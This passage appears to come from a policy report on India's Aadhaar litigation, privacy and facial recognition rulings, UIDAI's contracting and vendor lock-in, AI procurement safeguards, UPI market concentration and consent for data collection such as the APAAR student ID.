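UIDAI had enrolled most of the country before the Aadhaar Act existed, and Section 59 declared those earlier actions valid. In dissent, Chandrachud argued that Parliament could not do this, because it cannot pretend that safeguards existed in years when they did not. The majority upheld the section, reasoning that because the scheme itself was constitutional, cancelling the old enrolments would only make people enrol again. It preferred to ask those people for consent and let anyone who refused leave, though it acknowledged that people who relied on welfare would need Aadhaar anyway.

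This does not prove that scale decided the case, since the majority upheld the Act on its merits and might have done the same with ten million people enrolled. But scale clearly affected the remedies, as the dissent best shows. Chandrachud held that the entire programme since 2009 was unconstitutional, yet did not order UIDAI to delete the database at once. His proposed order would have barred anyone from using the data for a year and required UIDAI to destroy it if Parliament had passed no adequate law by then.

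The majority also imposed no consequence for the government's breaches of the interim orders, reasoning that the new Act had changed the situation those orders addressed. Chandrachud thought the government should have asked the Court to vary the orders.

AI would make a late ruling even harder to carry out. A court can order a ministry to delete transcripts of citizens' calls, but a model already trained on them would also need costly retraining. Offices may also have dismissed the clerks who did the work before AI.

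### How private use came back

Parliament amended the Aadhaar Act in 2019 to delete section 57, and changed the banking and telecoms laws so that customers could choose Aadhaar as one way to prove their identity. The amendment also let individuals bring criminal complaints for some offences, as the majority had recommended. It allowed children to leave the system on turning eighteen.

Another clause in the same amendment let the central government approve further uses of Aadhaar checks "in the interest of State". The 2020 rules under this clause covered public bodies. On 31 January 2025 the government extended them to private entities, for purposes that include innovation, "ease of living" and better access to services. A company now submits a proposal to the relevant ministry and, if that ministry supports it, the electronics ministry and UIDAI consider it.

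These changes partly answer the Court's objections. Private use now has a statutory basis, the checks are voluntary, and an official must approve each applicant. But commercial exploitation remains a worry, because almost any app could claim to make living easier. The 2018 majority said that any law allowing new uses of Aadhaar would be open to judicial scrutiny, and a court might well find these purposes too vague.

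Public offices also use Aadhaar in ways the law may not allow. Roy's *Supreme Court seeks Centre, ECI response on plea* describes a petition alleging that officials routinely accept Aadhaar as proof of age and residence for ration cards, driving licences and voter registration, although under section 9 of the Act Aadhaar is not evidence of domicile. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond. Jha's *Delhi High Court stays order making Aadhaar biometric attendance mandatory* reports that in October the Delhi High Court suspended an order requiring public prosecutors to record their attendance through Aadhaar.

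### Rulings in Jamaica and Kenya

Jamaica's Supreme Court reviewed a similar scheme before it opened. The country's 2017 National Identification and Registration Act required everyone to register and made refusal an offence. Three judges struck down the whole Act in April 2019, in *Julian Robinson v Attorney General*. The chief justice drew heavily on Chandrachud's dissent and preferred it to the Indian majority's reasoning. Jamaica's parliament passed a replacement in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary.

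Kenya's government created its national database in 2018 by amending an existing registration law, and signed up more than 35 million people the following spring. During that drive, the High Court barred officials from making registration compulsory or a condition of public services. Its January 2020 judgment in *Nubian Rights Forum v Attorney General* prohibited the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates, and allowed the system to proceed only once a comprehensive regulatory framework was in place. In October 2021 a High Court judge quashed the rollout of the identity cards because the government had not assessed the risks to personal data, as a new data protection law required.

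The timing of these rulings, before or after launch, does not fully explain their outcomes. Jamaica's law was harsher than India's, because people could be punished for not enrolling, and the three constitutions differ. The 2021 Kenyan ruling also shows that a judge can stop a system with tens of millions of people in it. Stopping it was easier because the ruling concerned a specific, unfinished step, nobody yet depended on the cards for food, and the government could do the missing assessment and start again.

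Kenya's approach is probably the most useful for AI. A duty to publish a risk assessment before launch is definite enough for judges to enforce without deciding whether the whole technology is acceptable.

### Whether officials comply

A ruling helps people only if officials carry it out. The Supreme Court's 2018 majority mentioned blindness as one reason an iris scan might fail, and said that people whose scans failed for that reason must still get their benefits. In April 2025 the Court issued twenty directions to remove related barriers in online identity checks, some of which ask users to blink at a camera. Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought one of the two petitions in that case.

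In November 2026, Jain returned to court and told the judges that many people with little or no sight still had to depend on others to complete Aadhaar's face check, and gave up some privacy in doing so. *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Court warned the central government and UIDAI that they could face contempt proceedings if they did not provide a detailed response and a fixed timeline. The Court said that convenience could not override disabled people's rights and noted that pensions, rations and banking all depended on the check.

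In a related case, a disabled candidate for NEET, the national medical entrance exam, requested other ways to verify identity. The Court listed the matter for a hearing in September 2026 (Bakshi, 2026, *NEET-UG*).

These disputes involve a fairly small engineering problem that UIDAI has had years to solve. The 2018 judgment set out a principle but no deadline, test or penalty, so someone with the time and skill had to return to court over each failure. A statute could instead forbid a ministry to launch a service until disabled users have successfully used it. The same rule should apply to AI assistants, so that they work for people who can't see a screen, hear a voice or speak clearly enough for the software.

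### The facial recognition cases

The next big test of the privacy ruling concerns a system that no statute specifically governs. In July 2026, AA Rahim, an opposition member of the upper house, asked the Supreme Court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law on it. Chatterjee's *CPI(M) MP moves Supreme Court against use of facial recognition tech* reports that the petition accuses Delhi Police of using facial recognition, smart glasses and a mobile fingerprint app at student protests that month. Police said they had identified more than 2,873 people with criminal records, according to The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage at Jantar Mantar* (2026), but the figure is a count of matches and doesn't show how many were wrong.

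The petition argues that police acted in a "complete legal vacuum". It cites the police's reply to an information request, in which they confirmed that they had not done a privacy impact assessment. In August the Court agreed to hear the case together with earlier petitions, according to The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026).

In a parallel case in the Delhi High Court, the central government defended videotaping protesters as a routine and lawful way to keep order (ANI, *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy*, 2026). That defence may be fair for a camera, but software that compares every face with a criminal database can also identify a stranger who has done nothing suspicious. The main legal question is whether a general power to keep order covers this. Singh argues in *Surveillance without statute* that India has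 no comprehensive law on facial recognition, and that cameras in stations, temples and cities already check faces against police watchlists. If the case takes as long as Aadhaar's did, the judges will be ruling on a much larger network than the one described in the petition.

Courts can move faster when a case is narrow. On 27 November 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered three companies in the Bajaj Finance group to stop using facial recognition cameras in branches and shops for anything except verifying customers' identities. It also forbade them to share the data, even within the group. Jha, in *Delhi High Court bars Bajaj Finance from using AI-facial recognition cameras*, reports that Justice Jasmeet Singh said profiling customers by matching their faces with data from Aadhaar raised a serious privacy question. The judge was also concerned about AI-based fraud. Thapliyal (2026), in *Profiling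 Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns*, reports that the court more broadly called the growing use of AI to process biometric data a serious concern.

The order binds only these companies. The judge sent the wider issues to a larger bench, including whether the central bank should forbid other lenders to do the same. The case still illustrates why a statute has to limit reuse. People who give their details to prove their identity for a loan don't expect a shop camera to recognise them later.

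### An operator that regulates itself

UIDAI runs Aadhaar, writes many of the rules for using it, approves the organisations that connect to it and handles complaints about it. When the Court ruled in 2018, only UIDAI or someone it authorised could start a prosecution under the Act. Chandrachud objected that this compromised the independence of the complaints process and that the Act had no provision on UIDAI's own liability. The 2019 amendment added fines for organisations that break the rules, but UIDAI brings those cases, and one of its own officers decides them first. Organisations can then appeal to a tribunal, but the fines and appeals do little for people whose complaint is against UIDAI.

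India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has provided the main outside scrutiny of UIDAI. It examined UIDAI's work from April 2014 to March 2019 and updated some figures to March 2021. UIDAI spent 8.93 billion rupees in 2020–21 and earned 3.22 billion from licence fees, charges and penalties. Some of that income comes from organisations that UIDAI is supposed to police, which gives it at least a mild reason to want more of them.

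The audit, which reached Parliament in April 2022, found that UIDAI had no system for analysing why identity checks failed, although the Court had relied on UIDAI's accuracy figure four years earlier. The auditor also found that UIDAI had not made sure that its partners' software could not store people's personal data. The 2018 majority had said there was "no possibility" of obtaining a second card, but by November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates. These were a tiny share of all Aadhaar numbers, and the cancellations show that UIDAI was looking for duplicates, but the judges had accepted an absolute claim that turned out to be false.

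Combining the roles may make sense at the start, because the people who build a system understand it best and a new regulator might take years to hire anyone competent. UIDAI could reasonably keep setting technical standards, such as those for fingerprint scanner quality. But it should not be the only source of evidence about its own errors or the judge of complaints against itself. The national auditor is independent but can only report and recommend, and in this case did so three years after the audited period ended.

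### What the AI Governance Guidelines require

The electronics ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, among them trust, fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint". They propose a governance group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and a larger role for the AI Safety Institute. They also recommend that companies assess risks, publish information about their systems and give users a way to complain. The guidelines rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary commitments, and advise against a separate AI law for now.

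The guidelines have no legal force by themselves, so a ministry could ignore them without breaking the law, and a woman who lost her rations because of a faulty AI flag could not sue under them. She would have to rely on the constitution, the food security law or the 2023 data protection law. Judges might consult the guidelines on good practice, and a ministry could make parts of them enforceable by writing them into a contract or statutory rules.

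The state needs a statute when it intrudes on people's privacy. The Court quashed the order on mobile numbers because a circular was not a law, and voluntary guidelines have an even weaker claim to be one. There are sensible reasons to hold back on general AI legislation, since the technology changes quickly and a broad law could overburden low-risk uses, but those reasons concern the regulation of private developers.

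### Applying the test to a benefits assistant

Suppose an Indian state launches a telephone assistant for welfare benefits. Like ASHA, the ration system's planned assistant, it answers general questions in several languages. It can also open the caller's records, explain why an application has stalled and pass a summary to an official. The state keeps recordings of the calls and wants to search them for signs that a household is too well off for rations.

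If the assistant answered only general questions and stored nothing that could identify the caller, it would hardly affect privacy, and the test might not apply. Opening a personal record does affect privacy, so the *legality* step requires a law that permits it. Neither a press release about the scheme nor the contract with the software supplier would be enough.

Helping people claim what they are owed is clearly a *legitimate aim*, but *suitability* needs evidence. If the assistant often gives wrong answers in Bhojpuri, it doesn't serve that aim for Bhojpuri speakers, even if it works well in Hindi. The state should know the error rate in each language before launch, and a court should ask for those figures.

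*Necessity* would rule out parts of the design. The assistant doesn't need to open a caller's record to explain a general rule, or keep a voiceprint when a one-time code would confirm who is calling. A human helpline is less intrusive in some ways, but it isn't equally effective if callers wait for hours. A fair comparison would use a properly staffed helpline, since the state controls how many people it hires.

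The search for ineligible households would probably fail at the *balance* stage. People would risk their rations by asking for help, so those with complicated circumstances might stop calling, which would defeat the purpose of the service. A state that wants to detect fraud should have to justify that separately. Under *safeguards*, someone outside the welfare department should be able to inspect the system and stop it.

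The statute for such an assistant should contain at least these provisions:

- **Functions:** A list of what the assistant may do, with a ban on deciding eligibility or closing complaints.
- **Data:** The records it may open, how long the state keeps recordings, and a prohibition on using them for policing, fraud detection or training other models.
- **Responsibility:** A named department that answers for the advice. Someone who misses a deadline because the assistant gave the wrong date should get more time.
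- **Choice:** A human route to the same service, which officials may not make slower in order to push people towards the assistant.
- **Accessibility:** Successful trials with disabled users, and in every language the service offers, before it opens.
- **Oversight:** An independent body with its own budget and power to suspend the service. It should publish error rates by language, and callers should be able to complain to it directly and then go to court.
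- **New uses:** A vote in the legislature for each one. A clause allowing any further purpose "in the interest of State" would undo most of the other limits.
- **Expiry:** An end date for the pilot, perhaps two years after launch, and instructions for deleting the data and restoring the old service if the legislature doesn't renew it.

A law this detailed can still accommodate technology that changes every few months, because it doesn't have to name a model or specify an error rate. The legislature can decide what the assistant is for and what the state may do with people's records, while the oversight body sets technical standards and revises them as models improve. A pilot could start before the law passes if it answers only general questions and keeps no personal data.

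## Buying and building without vendor lock-in

A law can give an oversight body the power to suspend an AI assistant, but the body will not use that power if the state has no other way to answer the public's calls. Vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that would cost too much or take too long to replace, often develops after the contract is signed, through decisions that seem sensible at the time.

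### How lock-in arises

Proprietary formats are one cause of vendor lock-in. Fingerprint software turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that describes the print, and then compares the templates. Every supplier computes those numbers differently. Aware's *Biometrics in Government*, a web page from a company in the matching business, advises governments to archive the original images for this reason. A government that kept only the templates would have to fingerprint everybody again to change supplier.

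Ordinary formats don't help if the buyer can't get the data out. A helpline company might hold five years of call records on its own servers under a contract with no terms for handing them over. Skills can be just as hard to recover. In March 2021 UIDAI had 349 staff at its headquarters and regional offices, and most of the people doing its work were on loan from other departments or came from outside agencies, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021).

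The last cause of lock-in is users' habits, which buyers easily forget. Clerks learn one set of screens and callers learn which phrases the system recognizes, so even a better replacement may lead to more mistakes for a few months.

UIDAI knew about most of this from the start. Its *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014) describes financial firms that built their systems around one maker's machines in the 1980s and 1990s, and then could not benefit when computing became cheaper elsewhere. But The Hindu's *Spawning identities in packets* reports that UIDAI's first enrolment software ran only on Microsoft Windows, which caused trouble with the state of Kerala, where public software had to be free software. A later version also ran on Linux.

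### Three matching systems behind one interface

Enrolment is much harder than a ration shop's fingerprint check, because UIDAI has to search the whole database to make sure the applicant doesn't already have a number. Nobody had done this for more than a billion people, so UIDAI bought three competing matching systems. They work together as follows:

1. UIDAI's own software sends a request to one of the systems in a common format, with a reference that the system uses to fetch the applicant's record.
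2. The system makes its own template, searches its database and replies in the same common format.
3. If it reports a possible duplicate, UIDAI's software asks the other systems to check.
4. If more than one system is highly confident that the person has already enrolled, UIDAI rejects the application automatically. Otherwise a member of staff decides.

UIDAI measured each system's accuracy and speed and sent more work to the better ones. It paid suppliers for completed searches rather than buying software licences upfront, so a supplier that fell behind lost income. A UIDAI spokesperson told Deccan Herald that no identity system had ever allocated work this way. UIDAI also used each duplicate that one system found to test the other two.

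The common format let UIDAI remove one supplier without stopping enrolment. UIDAI had also kept four encrypted copies of the original scans, so a new supplier could make its own templates from them. Redoing the templates for more than a billion records is still a big job.

But cross-checking can't reveal a duplicate that all three systems miss. Residents reported 5,388 cases of multiple Aadhaar numbers to UIDAI's Bengaluru office between 2015 and 2020, and the Comptroller and Auditor General of India took such reports as evidence that UIDAI's automatic clean-up was not working well enough.

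### Where UIDAI remained dependent

The design made the matching systems replaceable, but a single company, HCL Infosystems, ran nearly everything around them, including the data centres, the regional offices' computers and the technical helpdesk. In August 2012, HCL won a seven-year contract worth 19.8 billion rupees. Twelve companies expressed interest, but only two passed the technical evaluation. HCL also selected the three matching suppliers under this contract, so UIDAI's control over them was indirect.

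When the seven years ended, UIDAI extended the contract by nine months on the original terms. HCL then went to arbitration, and the tribunal directed a further extension of eleven months on the same terms. UIDAI was still using its 2012 contractor in 2021, which may be because HCL was hard to replace or only because the dispute took so long.

The penalties also failed to enforce the contract. The contract limited how often everyday identity checks could accept an impostor or reject the right person, and the Comptroller and Auditor General of India found regular breaches of both limits. UIDAI's own technology centre recommended penalties of 132.9 million rupees for the period up to January 2019, but UIDAI imposed none.

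This was a result of how the contracts were drafted. UIDAI could deduct up to 20% of certain quarterly payments to HCL, but not from the payments for biometric matching. HCL had already reached the 20% limit through other failures, so the matching errors cost it nothing extra. HCL could have penalised the matching suppliers, but a 2016 amendment, which UIDAI approved, required HCL to waive their penalties whenever UIDAI waived HCL's, so the suppliers paid nothing for the errors either.

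Competition for work probably didn't make up for this. UIDAI allocated work according to how well each system searched for duplicates at enrolment, but the breaches concerned the one-to-one checks that people face at ration shops. UIDAI did take some precautions with those checks. In a tender for checking software, it told bidders that it wanted a maker other than its existing three, to reduce risk. By October 2020 it had signed new contracts directly with three matching suppliers, with penalties for biometric errors. The auditor did not receive complete files on how UIDAI awarded its main contracts, so it gave no assurance about them.

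### Building the matcher and sharing the platform

UIDAI has since developed its own matching system with IIIT Hyderabad, an engineering institute. *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares it with UIDAI's three commercial systems on a sample of 20 million people. The new system wrongly flagged 35 of 34,812 new applicants as duplicates and missed 18 of 37,835 real duplicates, both well within UIDAI's targets. The researchers found it at least as accurate as the commercial systems. Most of them work for UIDAI, so this is a developer's test of its own product, but a buyer that can run such a test is in a strong position.

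The comparison stopped at 20 million people because the commercial systems were not available for larger tests. Aadhaar holds 1.55 billion records, so UIDAI could compare its suppliers' systems with its own on only about 1.3% of the database. A contract should give the buyer the right to test at full scale.

UIDAI's *The Invisible Shield* (2026) announced the new platform in February 2026. Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification* (2026) reported that it was already running in several states and would be complete "in the coming months". In May, Koner and colleagues wrote that the extension to all 1.55 billion records was still under way and needed "significant innovations".

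The platform runs on chips from the American company NVIDIA. One server with eight of them holds 40 million templates, so holding the whole database in memory would take about 39 servers and more than 300 chips. UIDAI now depends less on matching companies and more on a chip maker. That is probably a good trade, since UIDAI can buy the chips through many sellers and use them for years, but switching to another company's chips would take work.

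MOSIP, an open-source identity platform, gives other governments a different way to avoid lock-in. UIDAI built Aadhaar largely from open-source components but kept much of the finished system closed. MOSIP's developers publish the platform's code, so a government can hire a new firm to maintain it without the old one's permission.

A government that adopts MOSIP still has to obtain scanners, a matching system and data centres, and it usually needs a company to integrate them. For Sri Lanka's national identity project, one contractor was to handle development, implementation and maintenance, and all five shortlisted bidders were Indian, according to Biometric Update's *5 Indian firms shortlisted for Sri Lanka digital ID contract*. A country can adopt open software and still depend on one contractor, as UIDAI did on HCL.

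The biometric matching system is often the hardest part to open up. Koner and colleagues suggest that more than 160 countries and territories with fewer than 20 million people could use UIDAI's design, and that many of them can't afford a commercial system. They would still need the trained models, or enough fingerprints, faces and irises to train their own.

### Concentration on an open standard

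UPI users face little lock-in because they can switch apps and still pay the same shops, but two apps handle most of the payments. PhonePe had 45.1% of UPI payments by number in October 2026 and Google Pay had 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Their combined share was 77%, down from 85.1% two years earlier.

NPCI, which runs UPI, announced in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30% of payments, measured over the preceding three months. An app that reaches the limit has to stop signing up new users, but existing users can keep using it to pay. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI later moved the deadline to the end of 2024, and then to 31 December 2026.

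As of 30 November 2026, NPCI had not decided on that deadline. People familiar with the matter told Business Standard that a third postponement was likely, though probably a shorter one. They also said the cap might be raised, but even a 40% cap would leave PhonePe about five percentage points over.

The delay is partly about money. A fee on merchants would give smaller apps income to spend on attracting customers. Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026) reported that the fee would start on 15 October for certain payments above 2,000 rupees. On 13 October, VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reported that it had been postponed until after Diwali in early November, and it had still not started by the end of November. The fee may help smaller apps less than its supporters hope, since PhonePe and Google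 Pay would presumably collect most of it.

PhonePe's founder, Sameer Nigam, argues that the company's size doesn't deter competitors, because hundreds of millions of Indians have yet to join UPI and any app can compete for them. Its technology chief calls the risk to the system "a solved engineering problem", since the apps are interchangeable. Customers can indeed switch apps, but at PhonePe's current share, a day-long failure would disrupt about 370 million payments, and many customers would have to set up another app while trying to pay for something.

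The cap is hard to enforce because NPCI introduced it after PhonePe and Google Pay had become dominant, and enforcing it now would inconvenience the public. If their shares kept falling at the pace of the last two years, Google Pay would reach 30% in about eight months, but PhonePe would need nearly twelve years.

The same thing could happen with AI. If twenty departments can each choose any model through a common interface, they may all choose the same one, perhaps for good reasons, and its mistakes would then affect all of them. A government has an advantage over NPCI because it is the customer. It can decide before awarding contracts that no supplier will run more than, say, half of its essential assistants.

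### What an AI contract must secure

Dependence can arise at any layer of an AI service, so a contract that covers only the model leaves gaps.

| Layer | How dependence arises | What the contract must secure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Engineers tune the software for one maker's chips | A demonstration on a second make, or a fixed price for converting the software |
| Cloud | Records and security settings sit in one provider's formats, and moving them out costs money | Export in common formats at a fixed price, control of the encryption keys, and help with the move |
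| Model weights | The supplier of a closed model can change or withdraw it | For an open-weight model, a permanent right to run the copy. For a closed one, a fixed version and long notice before withdrawal |
| Fine-tuning data | The supplier keeps the examples that taught the model local rules | Ownership of every example, and the right to train another supplier's model on them |
| Usage logs | Only the supplier knows what people asked and where the model failed | Regular copies showing the question, answer, model version and any correction, within the limits of privacy law |
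| Test sets | The supplier chooses the questions and reports its own score | State ownership, secrecy from suppliers, and the right to test at full scale and publish the results |
| Integrations | One firm writes the links to ration and pension databases | The source code, documentation, and a trial in which another team connects a different model |

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a buyer's own examples, creates the same problem as fingerprint templates, because the changes it makes to one model's parameters are useless in another. The buyer can still reuse the examples, just as UIDAI could reuse its original scans. However, some frontier labs restrict customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, so a state that plans to use those answers as examples should first negotiate the right to reuse them.

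An open-weight model protects the state if the supplier withdraws the model, but the state still needs people who can run it. It could require its own staff to operate the service for a week each year without the supplier's help. This would quickly reveal missing passwords and undocumented steps. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend linking procurement and renewal to regular reports on outcomes, which would give a supplier a reason to care about results after winning the contract.

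UIDAI's experience with penalties applies directly, because states often buy AI through an integrator that resells another company's model. The state should be able to deduct penalties from its payments, including what it pays for the model, and the integrator should not be able to excuse the company whose model fails. No contract can remove some other risks, such as a foreign government ordering a lab to stop serving a country, because a notice clause won't bind that government.

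### UIDAI's agreement with Sarvam

Sarvam, an Indian company that builds language and speech models, supplies AI to UIDAI. According to PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government briefing, Sarvam's software will run on UIDAI's own premises and support ten Indian languages. It will interact with people by voice, give immediate feedback during enrolment and flag possible fraud.

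Running the service on UIDAI's premises is a safeguard because recordings and logs can stay with UIDAI, and a failure at Sarvam's own data centre needn't stop the service. But the briefing doesn't include the price, the length of the agreement or any error targets. It also doesn't include terms on who owns the fine-tuned models or whether UIDAI may keep using them after the agreement ends. It describes the software as "custom", which usually makes software harder to replace.

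Because Sarvam is Indian, relying on it carries less risk from foreign governments, but it can still raise its prices or lose its best engineers like any other company. The Indian government also supports Sarvam's model-building with money and computing worth 2.47 billion rupees. Officials who have backed a company as a national success may find it awkward to replace it.

UIDAI could publish the exit terms without revealing anything useful to fraudsters. A false fraud alert could delay an honest person's enrolment, and the public cannot know what Sarvam owes UIDAI if that happens often.

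### Moving a state assistant to another model

Suppose a state's benefits assistant answers 20 million calls a year. The current supplier charges 2 rupees a call, or 40 million rupees a year. A rival offers a three-year contract at 1.5 rupees a call, which would save 10 million rupees a year. The illustrative costs below compare a prepared state, which secured the terms in the table above and built its own test set, with an unprepared state that did neither.

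| Cost in millions of rupees (illustrative) | Prepared state | Unprepared state |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting logs and records | 1 | 4 |
| Reconnecting the ration and pension databases | 2 | 9 |
| Rewriting instructions and fine-tuning the new model | 3 | 8 |
| Testing in five languages | 2 | 10 |
| Running both models side by side | 5 (two months) | 15 (six months) |
| Retraining staff | 1 | 1 |
| **Cost of moving** | **14** | **47** |
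| Earlier spending on portability | 12 | 0 |

The unprepared state would spend 47 million to save 30 million, so it should stay. Its supplier can probably work this out, and could raise the price by about 14% before leaving became worthwhile. The prepared state gains by moving, so the supplier would have to cut its price by about 13% to keep the contract. Preparation can therefore pay for itself even if the state never moves. On these figures, though, the prepared state comes out only 4 million ahead if it moves, and a smaller service might not recover the cost of preparing.

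Comparing prices is easy, but the state also has to know whether the new model gives better answers. Suppose the state's test set has 400 questions in each of five languages, with answers that officials have checked. The old model gets 91% right overall and the new one 92%. The new model is two to four points better in Hindi, Urdu, Maithili and Bhojpuri, but accuracy in Santali falls from 83% to 76%.

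That is 28 more wrong answers out of 400, which is unlikely to be chance. With only 50 Santali questions, the same drop would be three or four answers and could easily be chance. If 2% of callers speak Santali, the move would give them about 28,000 more wrong answers a year.

The unprepared state could complete the move on time and within budget and would probably never find out whether it had been a mistake. The rival might advertise an excellent score in "Indian languages", and 28,000 bad answers among 20 million calls would barely affect the total number of complaints.

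The prepared state can also send most calls to the new model and keep Santali on the old one, much as UIDAI sends more work to the matching systems that perform best. This would give up only 200,000 rupees of the annual saving, although the old supplier might want a higher price for so few calls.

If the old supplier was allowed to train on past calls, test questions taken from those calls will favour its model, so officials should write some new ones. They should also add to the test set the mistakes that staff correct each month, as UIDAI did with confirmed duplicates. UIDAI still runs such tests. In June 2026 UIDAI (2026) announced the winners of a contest in which companies' software had to match children's faces and irises across a five-year gap. UIDAI used its own anonymised records in a controlled environment, and firms from Slovakia, the United States and Lithuania took the top places.

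### What suppliers can say in reply

Suppliers can reasonably object to some of these demands. A common interface handles only what most models can do. If one company releases a model that understands speech directly, without turning it into text first, a state whose interface accepts only text will have to wait to use it. Testing takes time, and a state that spends six months checking each model will usually be running an old one. Strict terms may also put off the best suppliers, since a frontier lab is unlikely to hand over the weights of its leading model for one state's helpline.

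UIDAI heard a version of this argument during a tender for fingerprint software, when a questioner proposed that the same company supply both the matching and the measure of image quality because the result would be more reliable. UIDAI insisted on a standard measure so that many makers' devices could work with the system. The concern about reliability had some merit. Koner and colleagues later found that a newer version of the standard measure predicted match scores only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. A version that UIDAI retrained for its own scanners reached 0.78. UIDAI improved the measure without giving up control, but it had to develop the skill to do so.

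The cost of portability also varies a lot between layers. Copies of logs, ownership of training examples and a private test set are cheap compared with the trouble they prevent, and they cause no delay. A ready test set speeds up the adoption of better models, because officials can get a first result in a day or two and spend their time on the answers that changed. Keeping a second model in service or demanding a permanent copy of the weights costs much more.

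A state should therefore pay for the expensive protections only where a stoppage would do serious harm. A six-month pilot that explains general rules can use the best closed model available, provided the state keeps the logs and the tests. A service that millions of people rely on for rations should have a second model that staff have already tried on live calls.

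## Collecting data and asking for consent

A state can use call logs and test questions to protect itself from its AI supplier, but they also record people's illnesses, debts and family troubles. Before collecting them, the state has to decide whether to ask permission and what happens to people who refuse. India has a very precise consent system for bank records, but it has also passed a law that lets public bodies do much of their work without consent.

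### An account aggregator request

Suppose Meena, a tailor, applies for a loan of 50,000 rupees through a lender's app, and the lender wants to see her bank statements. An account aggregator, one of the licensed companies that carry financial records between institutions, handles the request like this:

1. The lender tells the aggregator which records it wants, for what purpose and for how long.
2. Meena signs in to the aggregator, finds her accounts through her mobile number and links the ones she chooses.
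3. The aggregator shows her the lender's terms. She can approve or reject them, but she generally can't edit them.
4. If she approves, the aggregator creates a digitally signed consent record and sends it to her bank.
5. The lender asks for the data under that record. The bank checks the record, encrypts the statements so that only the lender can open them, and sends them through the aggregator.
6. The lender decrypts the statements and decides on the loan. The aggregator never sees what they contain.

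The Reserve Bank's rules and the network's technical standard prescribe the fields in the consent record. Meena's might look like this:

| Field | Meena's loan |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Assessing a loan application |
| Recipient | The lender, by name |
| Records | Transactions in one savings account |
| Period covered | 1 April to 30 September 2026 |
| Number of fetches | One |
| Storage | The lender may keep a copy for 30 days |
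| Expiry | The day after approval |

To withdraw consent, Meena cancels it in the aggregator's app. The aggregator notifies the bank and the lender, and the lender can't fetch anything more. But the aggregator can't delete the statements the lender already holds, so Meena has to rely on the lender to respect the storage limit. A one-off request is often over within minutes, so she would probably change her mind too late to stop it. Withdrawal is more useful for a consent that lets a lender check her account every month.

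### Adoption and understanding

Lending seems to drive most of the network's 500 million consents. Non-bank lenders accounted for 60.08% of consents in the financial year ending March 2025, according to Milwaukee Sun's *SecureDApp Unveils SecureCMS to Help Indian Banks and NBFCs*, a press release from a company that sells consent software. The release attributes the figure to data from Sahamati, the network's self-regulatory body.

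These numbers measure approvals, and a customer can approve a request without reading it. There is little published evidence on how well aggregator customers understand the terms, and research on other consent screens isn't encouraging. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 American university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Nearly all missed clauses that let the company share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment.

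An aggregator's consent screen is far shorter than that policy, so its customers may do better, though they may also be in more of a hurry because many need money. Sahamati could test their understanding by asking a random sample, just after they approve, who will receive their records and for how long. Results broken down by language would be more informative than another count of consents.

### When people cannot afford to refuse

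Consent protects people only if they can refuse without losing something they need. Meena could try a lender that accepts paper statements, though she might pay more. A widow who must tick a consent box to get her pension can't get it anywhere else. Her tick is good evidence that she wants the pension, but little evidence of whether she accepts what officials plan to do with her data.

Asking for consent in these conditions can even leave her worse off. If the department later shares her record with the police, it can cite her signature as consent. Without a signature, it would have to find a law that allowed the sharing, and a court could examine that law.

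A state should ask for consent only when it will provide the same service to people who say no. If it needs the data to pay a pension, it should say so, name the law that permits the collection, and use the data only for that purpose.

### The APAAR student ID

The Automated Permanent Academic Account Registry (APAAR) gives each student a lifelong academic ID linked to Aadhaar. The government describes it as voluntary. An October 2023 circular from the education ministry made parental consent compulsory, but the model consent form had no option to refuse.

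Parents in the eastern state of Odisha challenged the form. In December 2025 Justice Sashikanta Mishra of the Orissa High Court held that the form "does not appear to have been happily worded" and that a voluntary scheme should let parents refuse at the outset, according to IANS's *SC to direct CBSE to make APAAR ID opt-out option explicit* (2026). The judge told the authorities to consider the petitioners' draft of a revised form and to pass orders within two months.

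Meanwhile, the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), which runs national school exams, had made the ID harder to avoid. *Supreme Court Directs Centre, CBSE To Add Opt-Out Option* (Mehta, 2026) reports on a case brought by the parents of four students. Their lawyer, Indira Jaising, told the Supreme Court that two circulars in August 2025 had made the ID a condition of registering students in classes 9 to 12 for board exams. She argued that a child has a constitutional right to education, so the state can't treat schooling like a subsidy for which it may demand Aadhaar.

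On 20 July 2026 the Supreme Court said it would extend the Orissa safeguard to the whole country. The central government had already accepted the ruling, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to direct CBSE to adopt Orissa HC’s opt-out safeguard* (2026). *Supreme Court Directs Centre, CBSE To Amend APAAR Consent Form* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that by 25 July the Court had ordered the government and CBSE to add a way to refuse, and to collect and keep students' data strictly under the 2023 data protection law. The order also barred unauthorised sharing of the data.

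The order is an improvement, but adding a box to the form took more than two years and two courts. The box is also of little use if a child whose parents tick it can't register for an exam. At the July hearing, the Court said only that CBSE's circulars remained subject to existing law. The parents had asked for much more, arguing that APAAR had no basis in statute, failed the constitutional privacy test and allowed the state to track children from school into working life.

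The Court's instruction to follow the 2023 law also has a practical weakness, because most of that law has not yet taken effect.

### Benefits without consent under the 2023 Act

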